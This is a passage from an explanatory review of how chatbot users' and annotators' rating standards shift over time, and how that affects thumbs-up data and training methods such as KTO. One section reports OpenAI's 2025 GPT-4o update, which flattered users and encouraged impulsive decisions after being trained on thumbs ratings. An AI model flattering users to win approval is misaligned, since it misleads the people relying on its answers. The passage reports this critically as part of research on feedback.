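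In the 2022 data, sentences that followed at least one damaged sentence scored an average of 1.9 points lower than in the normal document, over 8,924 pairs of scores. The control sentences scored 0.26 points higher, over 2,378 pairs. In one English–German document, a translation that scored 100 in the normal version scored 67 immediately after a damaged sentence, while another scored 100 both times. The most common difference was zero.

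This is assimilation, because worse neighbouring sentences lowered the score. Knowles and Lo had expected lower scores, though they also considered contrast, in which an intact sentence would look better beside a ruined one. Their finding held in the 2019 and 2020 data too, but not in 2021, and in 2022 it held for every language pair except English–Japanese. The effect was small. A drop of 1.9 points is about 2 percent of the scale, while scores for the older Blizzard systems fell by 25 percent of their scale.

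A shared document could produce assimilation in several ways. A reader may need one sentence to understand a pronoun or technical term in the next, so damage to the first makes the second harder to follow. In that case the second sentence's quality to the reader, u, has really fallen, and the annotator is right to give it a lower score. Or the damage may make annotators more suspicious, so they look harder for faults in what follows. Knowles and Lo mention earlier work in which people trusted a translation system less after seeing it make errors. Most scores for the damaged sentences were close to zero, and ordinary mistakes may have less effect on the scores of nearby sentences.

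A rater who finds one bad sentence in a translated document has reason to suspect the rest, because one system translated all of it. Similarly, in Treisman and Williams's theory, a detected signal is evidence that signals are common. A voice from one synthesizer is not evidence about a competing synthesizer's voice, so raters mainly use it for comparison.

A conversation with a chatbot resembles the document more than the speech test. If the chatbot invents a reference in its second answer, the user may doubt a correct reference in the third and withhold a thumbs-up. But the same mistake in last week's conversation might make today's answer look good by comparison. This is an extrapolation from translated sentences, but it gives a reason not to treat all earlier answers as one context set.

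Knowles and Lo call it an open question whether annotators gradually adjust their scores to the general quality of what they read. Organizers of the 2018 evaluation had written that judges do. In the 2022 data, annotators' average scores varied from one batch of sentences to the next, but so did the quality of the translations, and Knowles and Lo could not separate the two. They recommend having everyone score the same calibration set first, partly to give annotators a common idea of the quality to expect.

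The 2022 scores also show that annotators given a fine scale don't always make fine distinctions. Some used much of the 0-to-100 range, while others effectively used only five or seven positions on it. People in Parducci and Wedell's experiment chose these same numbers of categories for themselves.

### When context helps

The effect of earlier items on a rating is not always an error. For *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues collected 2,574 short clips from people talking about their lives. Some annotators heard the clips from a monologue in their original order, while others heard clips from different people and monologues in random order. Both groups rated how positive and how excited each speaker sounded, and the speakers had rated their own feelings on the same two scales.

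Annotators who heard the clips in order gave higher ratings for positive feeling on average, and their ratings were closer to the speakers' own. For recordings made outside the exam period, the average gap between annotators' and speakers' excitement ratings was 1.67 points with the clips in order and 1.82 with the clips shuffled. However, annotators who heard the clips in order agreed slightly less with one another, perhaps because they interpreted the monologue differently.

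Here the earlier clips gave annotators useful information about the speaker. Earlier turns in a conversation can likewise show someone rating a chatbot what the user asked for and what has already been said. Removing all influence of earlier answers from the ratings would remove this information too. In the three-quantity model, this information belongs in u, while a change in strictness belongs in c.

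When texts are unrelated, raters can learn less from the previous item, and contrast seems more likely. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had annotators score 1,000 articles and web pages in random order, from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One annotator later said that after several subjective texts in a row, the next one had probably seemed more objective than it otherwise would have. The annotator thought this was because they had begun looking for signs of objectivity. This is one person's recollection, and the researchers did not test it against the scores.

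### The order of the questions

Labels can shift even when the tweets or answers stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All five versions used the same 3,000 tweets. On a single screen with all the options, people marked 26.8 percent as hate speech and 51.6 percent as offensive. Both shares were higher in every version that put the two labels on separate screens.

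The order of the tasks also mattered, with each label less common when it came second. Some people judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and then judged the same tweets for offensive language. They marked 33.5 percent as hate speech and 54.4 percent as offensive. People who worked in the reverse order marked 31.8 percent as hate speech and 59.0 percent as offensive. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second round.

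An earlier experiment cited in the same paper had a larger gap. People marked 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, and 39.3 percent when asked about offensive language first. After marking a tweet as offensive, people may feel less need to condemn it again.

These experiments varied the questions, not the quality of the tweets, so they are not evidence of contrast or assimilation between items. They do show that yes-or-no labels, which have the same form as thumbs ratings, can shift by several percentage points for reasons unrelated to the item. Moving a thumbs-down button, or adding a question about accuracy before it, might have an effect of similar size. A developer comparing approval before and after a model update should check whether the interface also changed.

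The differences also carried over into models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained a copy of the same language model on each of the five sets of labels. For offensive language, agreement between the model trained on the single-screen labels and each of the other four was between 0.68 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the other four was between 0.86 and 0.90.

### A direct test with chatbot answers

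These experiments tested synthetic voices, translations and tweets rather than chatbot answers. None of them gave people a run of good or bad chatbot answers and then counted thumbs ratings for an identical answer, and none varied what people had heard about a chatbot before rating it. The size of either effect on thumbs ratings therefore has to be inferred from other material.

A direct test would randomly assign people to read several weak answers or several strong ones, then have everyone rate the same middling answer thumbs up or thumbs down. With one shared answer per person, the test would need about 390 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in approval from 60 to 50 percent. Half of each group could see the shared answer in the same conversation as the earlier ones, and half in a new conversation. If the translation and speech results carry over, ratings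 should shift toward the quality of the earlier answers in the same conversation (assimilation) and away from it in a new one (contrast).

The experimenter could then distinguish a change in people's standards from a change in what they value by asking everyone to choose between the shared answer and another of similar quality. The test would still cover only recent experience.

### AI judges and batches

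Developers often replace human raters with a language model. If they send each answer in a separate request, the model doesn't see the previous answers, so a run of good ones can't make it rate later ones more harshly. Developers can save money by sending several answers in one request, but then the answers may affect one another's ratings.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested how batching affected seven models' labels for the 3,000 tweets from the human experiment. The models labelled each tweet for hate speech and offensive language, either alone or in a fixed, randomly chosen batch of six. The researchers also varied whether they asked for both labels together and whether they asked for the model's confidence. They ran every combination three times and collected about 756,000 labels of each kind.

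When the models labelled tweets in batches, the share they marked as offensive was 5.9 percentage points lower. Four models applied the hate speech label less often and three more often, but its average use rose by 1.8 points. Stated confidence was also lower for all seven models.

The batch results may be linked to the frequency effect. If models, like people, tend to spread responses evenly over the categories, batches should make a very common label less common and a rare one more common. When the models judged tweets one at a time in the basic version of the task, they labelled about 79 percent as offensive and 32 percent as hate speech. In batches, the averages for both labels moved towards one half. But four of the seven models moved away from one half on hate speech, so the evidence for this explanation is weak. The models may also just handle six tweets less carefully than one.

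An AI judge that gives consistent labels when a task is repeated can still be sensitive to batching. When Reiter and colleagues repeated the same task with the same model, the median agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When they changed the task design but used the same model and tweets, it was 0.76. A developer who checks an AI judge only by running it twice would miss most of this variation. The problem would be worse if the developer labelled last year's answers one at a time and this year's in batches, because the change in method could look like a change in quality.

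Experiments on people don't reliably predict how AI judges will behave. Asking for both labels together produced a contrast effect in people, who marked about 6 percentage points fewer tweets as offensive, but the models marked about 3 points more.

Because the batches were random, the experiment measured the effect of rating an item alongside others, not the effect of how good those others were. Testing for contrast would require placing the same item in a batch of strong items and in a batch of weak ones. This is much easier with a model than with people, because nothing carries over from one request to the next.

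## Thumbs-up data from deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots collect far more ratings than any laboratory could, from people with real questions. But users' expectations change while the company updates its model, new people sign up, and existing users start asking for different things. Approval can fall because of any of these changes.

### Who rates, and which answers

Most answers get no rating. Hearts are especially rare on Meta's chatbot, but thumbs are uncommon too. Users of Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2 percent of its reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). For BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports a thumbs-up on 2.6 percent of messages and a thumbs-down on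 2.2 percent. About 31 percent of BlenderBot's users gave at least one of these ratings, and 19 percent of conversations contained one.

People say they rate more often than these figures suggest. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users, and of the roughly 400 who said how often they gave thumbs ratings, 29 percent answered "most times" or "every time" they used the chatbot. This is partly compatible with the logs, because someone who rates a single answer in a long conversation can still say they rated that time. People may also overestimate how often they rate.

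Users don't choose answers to rate at random. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use one to end a conversation warmly. A message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart. Typed reactions are more often critical than approving. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 17 percent criticized the previous answer and 82 percent expressed no opinion, which leaves around 1 percent for praise. Hearts and typed replies from the same chatbot could therefore give opposite impressions of how satisfied its users are.

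Unrated answers are usually acceptable. Paid annotators judged 6,207 unrated BlenderBot messages and called 82.5 percent of them good. A complaint also does not always mean the answer was bad. Some WildChat users complained when the model correctly refused a request, and Han and colleagues' reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores because users rarely react to them with a heart.

### How companies use thumbs

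Asta's researchers considered thumbs too rare to measure success, so they used clicks on links, which occurred on at least 15 percent of the reports from one of Asta's tools. Meta's researchers chose hearts, partly because hearts predict whether people come back. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. The odds were 5 percent higher for the same difference in thumbs-up, and 7 percent lower for a higher share of thumbs-down.

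Han and colleagues tested their reward model, which predicts hearts, by scoring ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that these versions produced in live tests. The researchers then used the reward model to train two new chatbots and randomly assigned users to one of these or to a baseline. The chatbot they trained hardest for hearts got 28 percent more than the baseline, about 0.128 percent of messages compared with 0.100 percent. It was also more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and included "bye" in 2.8 percent of its messages, up from 0.7 percent.

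Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the chatbots, since users in all three groups had similar earlier experience on average. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether Meta's users had become stricter about giving hearts over the previous year. If they all had, every group would have given fewer hearts, but the differences between the groups might have stayed the same.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training for the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

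Thumbs ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they use the model. These users seemed to like the update, so the company released it even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

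In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. People might enjoy flattery for a few conversations and distrust it later, and a brief test would capture only the enjoyment. This problem differs from a shifting standard because the thumbs ratings rewarded the wrong quality, and could have done so even if every user's standard had stayed the same.

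### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

No company appears to have reported how approval of an unchanged model changed over time in its own thumbs ratings. The closest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The last option resembles a thumbs-down for both answers, so unlike a choice between them, it depends on how good the voter thinks an answer should be.

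Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models that should not have changed, because either the developer offered a dated version or the parameters were public and fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share was 17.1 percent.

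Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, and overall it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. The earlier and later votes were about five months apart on average. If the two answers in a pair are equally good and fail independently, this rise would roughly correspond to a fall in the thumbs-up rate for a single answer from about 61 to 52 percent, or from about 85 to 77 percent if they always fail together.

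Choices between the two answers were more stable. In 2024, the year in which visitors cast 92 percent of the votes, the stronger model's share of wins showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The threshold model predicts roughly this pattern if c rises. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months of the data, but there were few votes then, and they involved a small set of early models.

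Chen and colleagues repeated their estimate on different sets of votes to test other explanations.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Votes between any two changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
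| Same voter and same pair of models | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The same voters became stricter over time, so a change in who votes can't explain the whole rise. The log identifies voters by network address, though, so a few of them may be several people. Later newcomers were also stricter than earlier ones. A first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote on the same pair in May 2023. The later newcomers had not yet voted on Arena, so they may have become stricter by using other chatbots. They may also have been a different kind of person from the early visitors.

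Seeing one strong answer did not make people harsher in their next vote. Arena chooses which models people see, so Chen and colleagues could test whether a strong model in one vote affected the next. They found no clear effect in one analysis, and in another, a strong model made voters very slightly milder. In the sugar experiment, the last item also had little influence.

The models on the site improved greatly over the same period. The average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against the average model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4 percent of all votes in the first month and 20.6 percent in the last. Range-frequency theory predicts that this share will stay about the same when all answers improve together.

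Better AI may have raised voters' standards, but the data can't confirm it. Average model quality on Arena rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the data equally well. The arrival of new top models offers a sharper test, but the results are mixed. "Both are bad" votes on unchanged models fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo arrived in April 2024, then rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May. Two other arrivals had no clear effect, and a rise of 8.7 points in August 2024 coincided with a surge in traffic. These dates are when the models reached Arena, and voters may have first used them elsewhere or at another time.

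The most serious remaining difficulty is that the log doesn't contain the text of the prompts, only labels for things like language, coding and difficulty. Regular voters may learn which questions chatbots fail, and newcomers can pick up the same questions from friends or social media. If both groups ask these questions, they would get worse answers from the same models and could give lower ratings without having become stricter. Adjusting for the labels and the length of the conversation lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points, but these features explain 2 percent of the variation in votes. Chen and colleagues calculate that if unmeasured features of the prompts distorted the trend as much as the measured ones, both sets of features together would have to explain about 23 percent of the variation to remove the trend.

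The votes also don't show whether raters have a higher standard or are reading more closely. Someone who has learned to spot invented references will see more faults in the same answer, which lowers u but leaves c unchanged.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) notes that Arena's visitors also come to test models, whereas WildChat better reflects everyday tasks. People who compare models for fun may keep up with new ones more than ordinary users do. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of people using a chatbot for search, frequent ChatGPT users were more likely than others to say that answers met or exceeded their expectations. Experience may teach people what a chatbot can do and how to ask for it. Disappointed users may also have stopped using it, leaving the satisfied ones as frequent users.

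### Other reasons for a falling approval rate

The Arena study holds the model fixed, but the model behind a company's own thumbs data usually changes over time. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name, so a user who complained that the model had got worse could have been right.

Prompts change as well. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding prompts. The share of instruction-following prompts appeared to fall, but mostly because LMArena had switched to a stricter program for labelling them. A developer who adjusts approval ratings for prompt difficulty therefore has to check that the measure of difficulty stayed the same.

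The interface can change both how many people rate and what they are rating. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) gave significantly more feedback with an experimental interface than with ChatGPT's, but did not rate the quality of the output significantly higher. A redesign can change even scores based on comparisons. In 2025, Arena began letting people continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that continued from the earlier answers. About 30 percent of votes then came from these continued conversations, and including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models.

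Selective rating can lower approval on its own. Suppose people would approve a share P of all answers if they rated every one. They actually rate an answer they like with probability a, and one they dislike with probability b. The share of thumbs-up in the log is then

aP / (aP + b(1 − P))

If P, the share of answers people like, is 60 percent, and people rate 2 percent of the answers they like and 2 percent of those they dislike, then 60 percent of the logged ratings will be thumbs-up. If the novelty wears off and they rate only 1 percent of the answers they like, but still 2 percent of those they dislike, that share falls to 43 percent, even though their standards and the quality of the answers haven't changed.

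These causes often occur together. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) found that average ratings of a health-coaching chatbot fell from 4.36 in the first five turns of a conversation to 4.12 after turn 15. Users might have become harder to please as the conversation went on. But the chatbot also used its software tools much less in later turns, and people with difficult problems may have had longer conversations. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which covers more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from late 2024 to late 2025. Its researchers warn that who rates, what they rate and which models are available all changed over that time.

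### Film ratings as a partial parallel

Films don't change after release, so their ratings avoid one of these problems. Koren (2010), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, analysed more than 100 million star ratings that about 480,000 Netflix customers gave from the end of 1999 to the end of 2005. In early 2004 the average jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Ratings also rose among customers who had been rating since before 2003, so newcomers alone didn't cause the jump. Some of the increase came from people watching films that suited them better, perhaps because of better recommendations. The rest looks like a change in how people used the scale, which Netflix may have caused by changing the stars' labels.

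Older films also got higher ratings than new ones, probably because people choose them more carefully. A chatbot's approval could rise in the same way if users learned its strengths and stopped asking it for things it did badly. This rise would hide any drop in ratings caused by users expecting better answers.

Koren points out that a customer who once gave three stars to mean "neutral" may later use them to show dissatisfaction. Predictions improved much more when the model let a customer's average rating change from one day to the next than when it allowed only a gradual drift. Mood could cause such daily changes, but so could different family members using the same account.

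People do not always become stricter raters after years of using a service. The film ratings rose, while verdicts on Arena's unchanged models became harsher. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of an online labour market in which average scores rose sharply without a matching improvement in quality.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

No published study of chatbot logs isolates the effect of expectations. Companies could do so by extending the tests they already run.

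A staggered release is one way to test whether expectations affect ratings. Suppose a company gives a better model to a random half of its users on March 1 and to the rest on April 1. In April, everyone has the same model and rating buttons, but the first half has had an extra month to get used to the model. If that half approves of fewer answers, the extra experience is the likely cause. A release that starts with paying customers or a single country is less useful, because those users may differ from the rest in other ways.

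The first half may also have learned to ask harder questions during the extra month. The company could check this by occasionally showing users in both halves the same saved prompt and answer and asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Lower approval from the first half would then have to come from a higher standard or closer reading.

Companies could also switch users at random to a better or worse model and then back. After Meta's test, for example, all three groups could have returned to the same chatbot, and the researchers could have compared how many hearts they gave. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent drop in hearts, they would have needed about 1.5 million answers per group, or more if they accounted for the similarity between ratings from the same person. Each group in Meta's test had at least a million prompts, so a test of this size is feasible. The researchers would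 also have to check who stopped using the chatbot, because a poor model may drive away its strictest users and leave the lenient ones.

OpenAI accidentally created a version of this when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. Users had one model, then a more flattering one for a few days, then an earlier version again. If users had approved of that earlier version less after the flattering update than before it, that would have suggested contrast. OpenAI's two accounts give no approval rates for these periods. Even with those rates, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI announced that the update had been too flattering, which may have changed what users looked for in an answer.

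Researchers outside the companies can show old answers to new people. Chen and colleagues propose having people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate saved pairs of answers, with a later follow-up to see how long any effect lasts. Suitable material already exists, because LMArena has released 140,000 conversations from 2025 with full text and votes, including "both bad". But the original voters wrote their own prompts, and people may judge answers to someone else's question differently. So it would be safer to collect new votes on these answers both now and a year later, leaving out any question whose correct answer might change by then.

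## Training on ratings collected from earlier models

A developer with thumbs ratings from several versions of a chatbot will usually want to train the next version on all of them, because ratings are scarce and most may come from older versions. But if users' standards rose as the chatbot improved, a thumbs-up was easier to get in the first year than in the third.

### A log from three versions

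Suppose a log contains equal numbers of ratings from three versions of a chatbot, whose answers have an average quality of 4, 6 and 8. The rater's standard c lies halfway between a fixed level of 5 and the current version's average, so it rises from 4.5 to 5.5 and then to 6.5. The noise in each judgment has a standard deviation of 2, so the probability that an answer of quality u gets a thumbs-up is

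Φ((u − c) / 2)

These numbers are an illustration, not estimates, and they assume contrast.

| Version | Average quality | Rater's standard | Approval of an answer of quality 6 | Push from KTO with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4.5 | 77% | Up |
| Second | 6 | 5.5 | 60% | Up |
| Third | 8 | 6.5 | 40% | Down |

KTO with equal weights therefore makes an answer of quality 6 more likely if it came from the first or second version, but less likely if it came from the third. If all three versions wrote the same short text, the effect would depend on how many of its ratings came from each version. With equal numbers from each, its approval would be 59 percent and KTO would make it more likely. If eight in ten ratings came from the third version and one in ten from each of the others, its approval would be 46 percent and KTO would make it less likely.

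A worse answer can also have a higher approval rate than a better one. An answer of quality 5.5 from the first version gets a thumbs-up 69 percent of the time, while an answer of quality 7 from the third gets one 60 percent of the time. At the start of training, KTO pushes up the probability of the worse answer about twice as hard. This reversal happens whenever the first version's answer is worse by less than 2, the difference between the two standards. If quality is normally distributed within each version, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the worse answer has the higher approval rate in about one in seven random pairs from two different versions.

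The chatbot's improvement is still visible in the log. With that spread of quality, users approve of 42 percent of the first version's answers, 58 percent of the second's and 73 percent of the third's. With a fixed standard of 5, the rates would have been 34, 66 and 88 percent, so the moving standard reduces the measured improvement by a little under half. If the standard had risen as fast as quality, all three versions would have the same approval rate, and nobody could tell from the ratings that the third version's answers were better than the first's.

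The damage to a new model depends on how the earlier versions differed in their writing. KTO trains on each answer's text and its thumbs-up or thumbs-down, usually without a record of which version wrote it. Suppose the first version often began with a compliment. Among answers of equal quality, those with a compliment would have more thumbs-up, because most of them were rated when users were easier to please. Training would then make compliments more likely, even if no user cared about them.

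### One pair of weights for three standards

KTO's class weights seem to offer a way out, since a developer can make thumbs-down count for more if raters were too generous. With weights λ_D and λ_U on desirable and undesirable answers, KTO pushes an answer up when its approval exceeds

t = λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

In the three-version log, this means that the answer's quality must exceed

c + 2Φ⁻¹(t)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. The weights add the same amount to every version's dividing line. Balancing the two classes, for example, sets t at the log's overall approval rate of 57.5 percent and moves the lines from 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 to about 4.9, 5.9 and 6.9. The lines are still one unit apart. The answer of quality 5.5 from the first version now gets about five times as strong a push as the answer of quality 7 from the third.

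To put the dividing line at quality 6 throughout, the developer would need to give thumbs-down 3.4 times the weight of thumbs-up for the first version, 1.5 times for the second and 0.67 times for the third. Choosing these weights requires knowing the raters' standards, which the developer can't infer from the thumbs alone. Balancing the classes separately within each version would be worse. It would put the lines at 4.1, 5.9 and 7.7, because each answer would have to exceed roughly the average quality of its own version.

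### Reweighting and relabelling

Researchers have put much more work into a different problem with old logs, which is that the answers in them are not the ones a new model would write. A common correction is importance weighting. It multiplies the influence of each logged answer by

π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)

which is the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. An answer that the new model would write ten times as often counts ten times as much. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several methods that reduce the weight of answers the current model is unlikely to produce. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses the same idea to estimate, from old preference data, what training on fresh answers would have aimed for.

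Importance weighting corrects how often each answer counts but leaves its thumb alone. Let p_old(y) be the probability that a user of the old version approves of answer y. Averaging the weighted thumbs over the old log gives

Σ π_old(y|x) · [π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] · p_old(y) = Σ π_new(y|x) · p_old(y)

The right-hand side describes how the old model's users would judge the new model's answers. To find out how the new model's users would judge them, the developer would need p_new(y) instead.

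Suppose a new model writes answers with the same average quality and spread as the third version in the three-version log. Perfectly reweighted ratings from the first version predict that users will approve of 92 percent of its answers, while those from the second predict 84 percent and those from the third predict 73 percent. These predictions differ only because the raters had different standards. If the new model's users have a standard of 6.5, only the prediction of 73 percent is right.

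The weights used in training are always positive, so they can't reverse the direction in which any one version's ratings push the model. Reweighting might still reduce the error by accident, because the new model probably writes more like the third version than the first, and most of the weight would then go to ratings made under one standard. But the few first-version answers that gain weight would be the ones most like the new model's, and the users who rated them were the easiest to please.

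*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies importance weighting to the reward model. A reward model learns from the starting model's answers, but during training it has to score answers from a language model that keeps changing. The researchers therefore retrain the reward model with new importance weights as the language model changes. Retraining after every few updates was enough to clearly outperform standard methods in summarization and chatbot tasks. The method requires the probability of each answer under the model that wrote it. A company that has kept its old models could calculate this for the answers in its own log, but the ratings would still reflect raters' standards at the time.

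Importance weights also become unstable for long answers, because the weight of a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens (the words and word fragments a model writes one at a time). If the new model makes each of 200 tokens 5 percent more probable, the answer's weight is about 17,000. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) consider these weights impractical for language models in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, because their variance typically grows exponentially with answer length.

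### Why more data doesn't help

Thumbs contain many errors that have nothing to do with expectations, such as a slip of the finger or a misread answer. If each thumb goes the wrong way with probability f, an answer with a true approval rate of p has an observed rate of

p′ = f + (1 − 2f)p

If every rater has a standard of 5.5 and one rating in five is wrong at random, approval of a quality 7 answer falls from 77 to 66 percent, while approval of a quality 5.5 answer stays at 50 percent. The better answer still has the higher approval rate, and KTO with equal weights pushes every answer in the same direction as before. Balanced weights also give the right direction, because the errors change the overall approval rate by the same formula as the rate for each answer. Random mistakes therefore make training slower and noisier, and a developer can compensate by collecting more ratings.

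Collecting more ratings doesn't correct for a shift in raters' standards, and it makes the wrong ranking more likely. In the earlier example, an answer of quality 5.5 came from the first version and an answer of quality 7 from the third. If each has ten ratings, luck puts the better answer ahead about a quarter of the time, but if each has a thousand, the worse answer almost always comes out ahead.

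The KTO loss is flat at both ends, which Ethayarajh and colleagues value as a defence against labelling errors. That would rarely help here, because a thumbs-up for a decent answer from the first version is neither hard to fit nor obviously wrong.

### When pooling is harmless

If raters' standard stayed the same, a developer can pool the ratings without correction. Logs from a single version are also safer, because raters who have used only that version are more likely to share a standard. If that shared standard is too high or too low, it shifts a single cutoff between thumbs-up and thumbs-down for all the answers, which one pair of class weights can correct. But standards can differ or change even when the version stays the same. Users may still be adjusting in the first weeks after a release, and verdicts on Arena's unchanged models became harsher over more than a year.

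Ratings from several versions can also be harmless if people judged all the answers to any one prompt by the same standard, even if the standard differed between prompts. The answers to each prompt are then ranked correctly, and a separate baseline for each prompt, as in DRO, removes most of the difference between prompts. Cao and colleagues give another reason to use such a baseline. They prove that, for a broad class of methods, training on old data leaves the best possible model unchanged only if the method either uses importance weighting of whole answers or combines a penalty for moving away from the reference model with a particular baseline. The natural choice for that baseline is the average over a group of answers to the same prompt. Their proof assumes one fixed reward for each answer, so it wouldn't cover a group that mixes ratings from several periods.

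KTO has no such baseline, so getting the order of the answers right protects it only partly. Suppose users of the third version rate two answers to one prompt, with qualities of 5 and 6, and approve of them 23 and 40 percent of the time. KTO lowers the probability of both answers, pushing harder on the worse one, so their order is preserved. But the probability taken from them goes to other answers, which nobody has rated and which may be worse than both.

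This condition is also of little use for ordinary logs, because most prompts there have only one rated answer and so no order to preserve. The model has to learn from differences between prompts, many of which come from different periods.

### The case for a moving standard

Ratings may be more useful for training if raters' standards rise as the chatbot improves. With a standard of 5, raters give a thumbs-up to 93 percent of answers of quality 8 and 98 percent of answers of quality 9. With a standard of 6.5, they give one to 77 and 89 percent. The stricter raters give fewer thumbs-up, but the gap between the two kinds of answer is 12 percentage points instead of 5, so their ratings distinguish them better. If users never became harder to please, a good chatbot would eventually get a thumbs-up for nearly everything, and its ratings would be of little use for improving it.

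*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar argument about people who train robots and simulated animals. The researchers asked online participants to teach a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route without walking through certain squares. Participants learned at the start that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, then watched it behave that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but indirect route. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

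The researchers compared ratings of the first step in the third round, which was identical for everyone. The average rating was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. Only the difference between bad behaviour and the other two was statistically significant. This is a contrast effect produced by a change in the learner itself. Because participants had both heard how good their dog was and seen how it behaved, the experiment can't separate those two sources of expectation.

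MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback measures an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the learner usually does. A trainer can therefore reward a mediocre action while the learner is performing badly, then discourage it once the learner can do better. Praise also fades as a good habit becomes established, so the trainer can concentrate on what still needs work.

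Treating such feedback as a fixed score can teach the wrong behavior. In one test, the researchers trained a small robot with TAMER, an earlier method that learns the score a person would give each action. They gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball and then taught it to drive forward near a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once more for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still until driving forward had the higher estimate. Their own method, COACH, treats any reward as a reason to repeat an action and did not have this problem. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later showed that COACH can also learn poorly, even from advantage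 feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges.

### What happens to a moving baseline in an old log

COACH uses each piece of feedback within moments to update the same learner the trainer was reacting to. A chatbot developer may use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down a year later to train a different model. This delay undermines the case for a moving standard, as the calculation below shows.

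In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a baseline from every reward, usually the average reward. A rater whose standard follows the chatbot's quality has in effect done this subtraction already. Suppose a model answers a question in one of two ways, A with quality 5 or B with quality 7, and already chooses B 90 percent of the time. Raters give each answer a score of u − c. In REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, the average push towards B is

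(share of B) × (score of B) × 0.1 − (share of A) × (score of A) × 0.9

The table compares training on the model's own answers with training on a log from an older model that chose A and B equally often. The shares are shares of the training data, and the factors 0.1 and 0.9 are the model's current probabilities of choosing A and B.

| Rater's standard | Push towards B, own answers | Push towards B, older log |
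|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

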